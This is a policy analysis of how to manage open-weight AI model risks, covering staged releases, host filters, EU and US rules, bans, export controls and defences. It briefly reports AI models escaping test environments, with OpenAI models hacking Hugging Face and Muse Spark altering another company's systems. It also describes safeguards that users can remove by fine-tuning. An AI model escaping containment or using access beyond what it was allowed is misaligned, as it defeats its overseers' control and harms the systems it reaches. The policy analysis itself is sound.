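### Delaying a release or publishing a weaker model

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages because the model could be misused. It first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then gave more customers access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* presents this as a good example, though Zhipu helped write the framework. The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish "green" models with basic precautions, should restrict or stage the release of "yellow" ones, and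 should hold back "red" ones.

A staged release lets the developer look for misuse on its own servers before it releases the weights and can no longer monitor the model. It also gives defenders time to fix vulnerable systems, if the delay is long enough. If defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every eight weeks, a twelve-day wait, like the one between K3.1 Pro's launch and the release of its weights, would leave 86% of them exposed. Six months would leave about 10%. The wait helps less if defenders can't use the model, or an equally good one, in the meantime.

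A short delay before releasing the weights costs the developer little, because no one else can sell the model until then. If the delay is longer, customers who need a private copy may choose a competitor's model.

Developers could also publish part of a model and keep the rest on their own servers. But the two parts would have to exchange data for every token, which would slow the model down. Casper and colleagues also warn that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small.

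Publishing only weaker models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, is simpler and adds little risk, but hospitals, researchers and defenders don't get a private copy of the best model. Competitors can also still publish stronger models. Fifteen months after gpt-oss, Moonshot published the far more capable K3.1 Pro.

### What hosts, download sites and cloud companies can do

Companies that host open models can keep some of the safety controls that are otherwise lost when the weights are published, because they handle every prompt and answer on their service. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should therefore focus more on the companies that provide access to models.

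Abusive customers can look for the host with the weakest filters. If one host's filter returns an error, a gateway such as OpenRouter might accidentally help them by sending the request on to a host that answers it. Gateways could run their own filters, but customers could still buy directly from hosts. Strict filters also drive away honest customers, such as security companies whose work looks like an attack.

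Revenue-share licences could help limit misuse. Moonshot already requires large hosts to sign agreements, and could add a requirement to monitor for misuse. It could then give early access to new models only to the large hosts that comply. Small hosts don't need an agreement, so they would be unaffected.

Download sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model or require people to apply for access. Researchers have to apply to Hugging Face for the biology documents that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks. Removal is most useful against versions that someone has modified for crime, because many people who download them couldn't have made them themselves. But Casper and colleagues say sites struggle to find all the models that break their rules, because there are so many models and testing each one is expensive. New methods can trace a model's origins from its weights alone, even if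 someone has renamed it, which could make the search easier.

Existing copies are also easy to pass on. Even K3's 1.4 terabytes take only about three hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection.

Cloud companies that rent out chips usually see much less than hosts. They know who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but they don't normally read the customer's prompts. To them, a criminal running K3 on eight chips would look much like a startup doing the same. Identity checks would still make it easier for police to trace an attack, and the cloud company could then close the account. But identity checks wouldn't help against someone who uses a stolen account, owns a server or runs a smaller model on a laptop.

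### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers who publish the weights, architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

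This exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a little over half the threshold. K3 has almost three times as many parameters, so it may well exceed the threshold. K3 probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption anyway, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate agreement for some commercial uses.

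The Act doesn't ban publishing weights. The Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall wouldn't remove private copies. The threshold is based on how much computation a developer used, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is.

American rules are looser. In August 2026 the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing models before release, according to Xinhua (2026), which cited American media. It followed a June executive order that allowed the government to examine certain models in the 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though the government could later ask to review open-weight models if they improved enough. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, so these details come from unnamed people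 who know about it.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies. MacCarthy argues that a company's decision to publish a model shouldn't excuse the model from safety testing. For example, a contractor's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet during a test, and it altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, so the framework would not cover it.

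Testing open models is useful even though users can remove the safeguards, because testers can remove them too and find out how dangerous the model is without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. For now, the exemption probably adds little risk, since American open-weight models are weaker than K3.1 Pro.

MacCarthy wants Congress to make testing mandatory for both open and closed models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring foreign developers to pass tests on hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before selling in the United States.

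### Could a government enforce a ban?

Mandatory tests would achieve little if a government couldn't restrict models that failed. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it.

It would be easiest for the United States to stop American developers from publishing new models, although they might challenge a ban in court. Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free speech protections in case they do.

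A ban could also work against large American hosts, cloud companies and download sites. MacCarthy argues that this would make a dangerous model much harder to get and unattractive to ordinary businesses. He compares it to bans on guns, which governments enforce even though some criminals ignore them. The comparison is imperfect because one surviving copy of a model can supply everyone who wants it. He accepts that US law can't easily reach companies abroad and wants the United States and China to cooperate against dangerous models.

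Export controls are a poor fit for published weights because, as Tech Policy Press explains, nobody can contain weights after publication. National Law Review reports that a January 2025 rule required licences to export the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but didn't apply to published weights. So nothing changed for open-weight models when the government formally dropped this control in November 2026.

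The government has found it easier to control closed models. Its June order to Anthropic treated foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 as an export, even though the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown (2026) warned that the same reasoning could apply to many other AI services. But *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that even this restriction was hard to sustain because people could get similar abilities elsewhere.

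Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosts and cloud companies are obvious candidates because they control the servers that large models need. Controlling downloads would be harder. Another article in Just Security objects that developers would have to check everyone's identity, which would end open access and do little about misuse inside the United States.

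China could restrict the supply of new models more effectively, because most of the leading open-weight developers are there. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites reports in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on these models. Uren doubted that the Chinese government would tolerate the release of ever more powerful models with easily removed safeguards. But Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro in November.

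A ban could also hurt defenders. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. The company tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the data because it contained real attack commands. It then ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. If the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have lost this option, while criminals could have kept using their own copies.

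### Preparing for abilities that will spread

Defenders can use the lag between closed and open-weight models to fix software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak give security companies and researchers access to advanced models for this purpose. In July, the Linux project disclosed 442 flaws in the core of its operating system in three days. Uren's newsletter said researchers had probably found them with AI, though this wasn't confirmed.

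Hospitals and small companies can take a long time to install fixes, because an update may interrupt their work. Better software also doesn't stop an intruder who has a working password. According to Uren's sources, a hacker recently used valid credentials to enter Romania's land registry. The hacker then wiped its systems and backups, which halted the country's property market. Stronger login checks and an offline backup would have helped more than fixing software flaws.

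To reduce biological risks, companies that make DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, so that someone who gets instructions from a model might still be unable to get the materials to follow them. This works well only if all suppliers take part, which is a reason to make the checks mandatory.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats these defences as part of deciding whether a model is safe to publish. A release might be acceptable in a well-prepared society but too risky elsewhere, and published weights reach every country at once, including the least prepared. Better defences also protect against misused closed models and stolen weights, so they are worth paying for even if open-weight developers stop publishing.

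### A careless user, a criminal and a state

A careless user doesn't mean to cause harm but may give an agent too much freedom or accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Models can also cause trouble without being told to. MacCarthy cites researchers who found that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment, although it didn't break into anyone else's systems. A criminal wants to cause harm but has limited money and skill, while a state can employ experts, buy servers and collect its own data.

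The table gives rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Measure | Careless user | Criminal | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse | Useful, but ordinary fine-tuning can weaken it | Weak, because others share versions without refusals | Almost useless |
| Filtering training data | Useful for biology, unproven for hacking | Adds cost and requires dangerous data | Weak, because it can supply the data |
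| Worst-case testing | Helps only if the developer acts on the results | Same | Same |
| Delaying a release | Little effect | Gives defenders time | Gives defenders time, unless the state has an equally good model |
| Filters and monitoring at hosts | Strong | Stops those who don't find a weaker host or run a copy | Almost useless |
| Removal from download sites | Strong | Makes modified models harder to find | Almost useless |
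| Identity checks by cloud companies | Little effect | Make criminals easier to trace | Weak |
| National ban | Strong within the country | Weak once copies exist | Almost useless against a foreign state |
| Fixing software and screening DNA orders | Limit the damage from accidents | Strong where organisations use them | Partial, because a state has other methods |

The three groups aren't fully separate. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and share the modified model with people who couldn't have done it themselves. Filtering the training data makes the team's work take more resources, and removing modified models from download sites makes them harder to share, so the two measures work better together.

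Against criminals who run K3.1 Pro privately, the main protections are software fixes and better login security.
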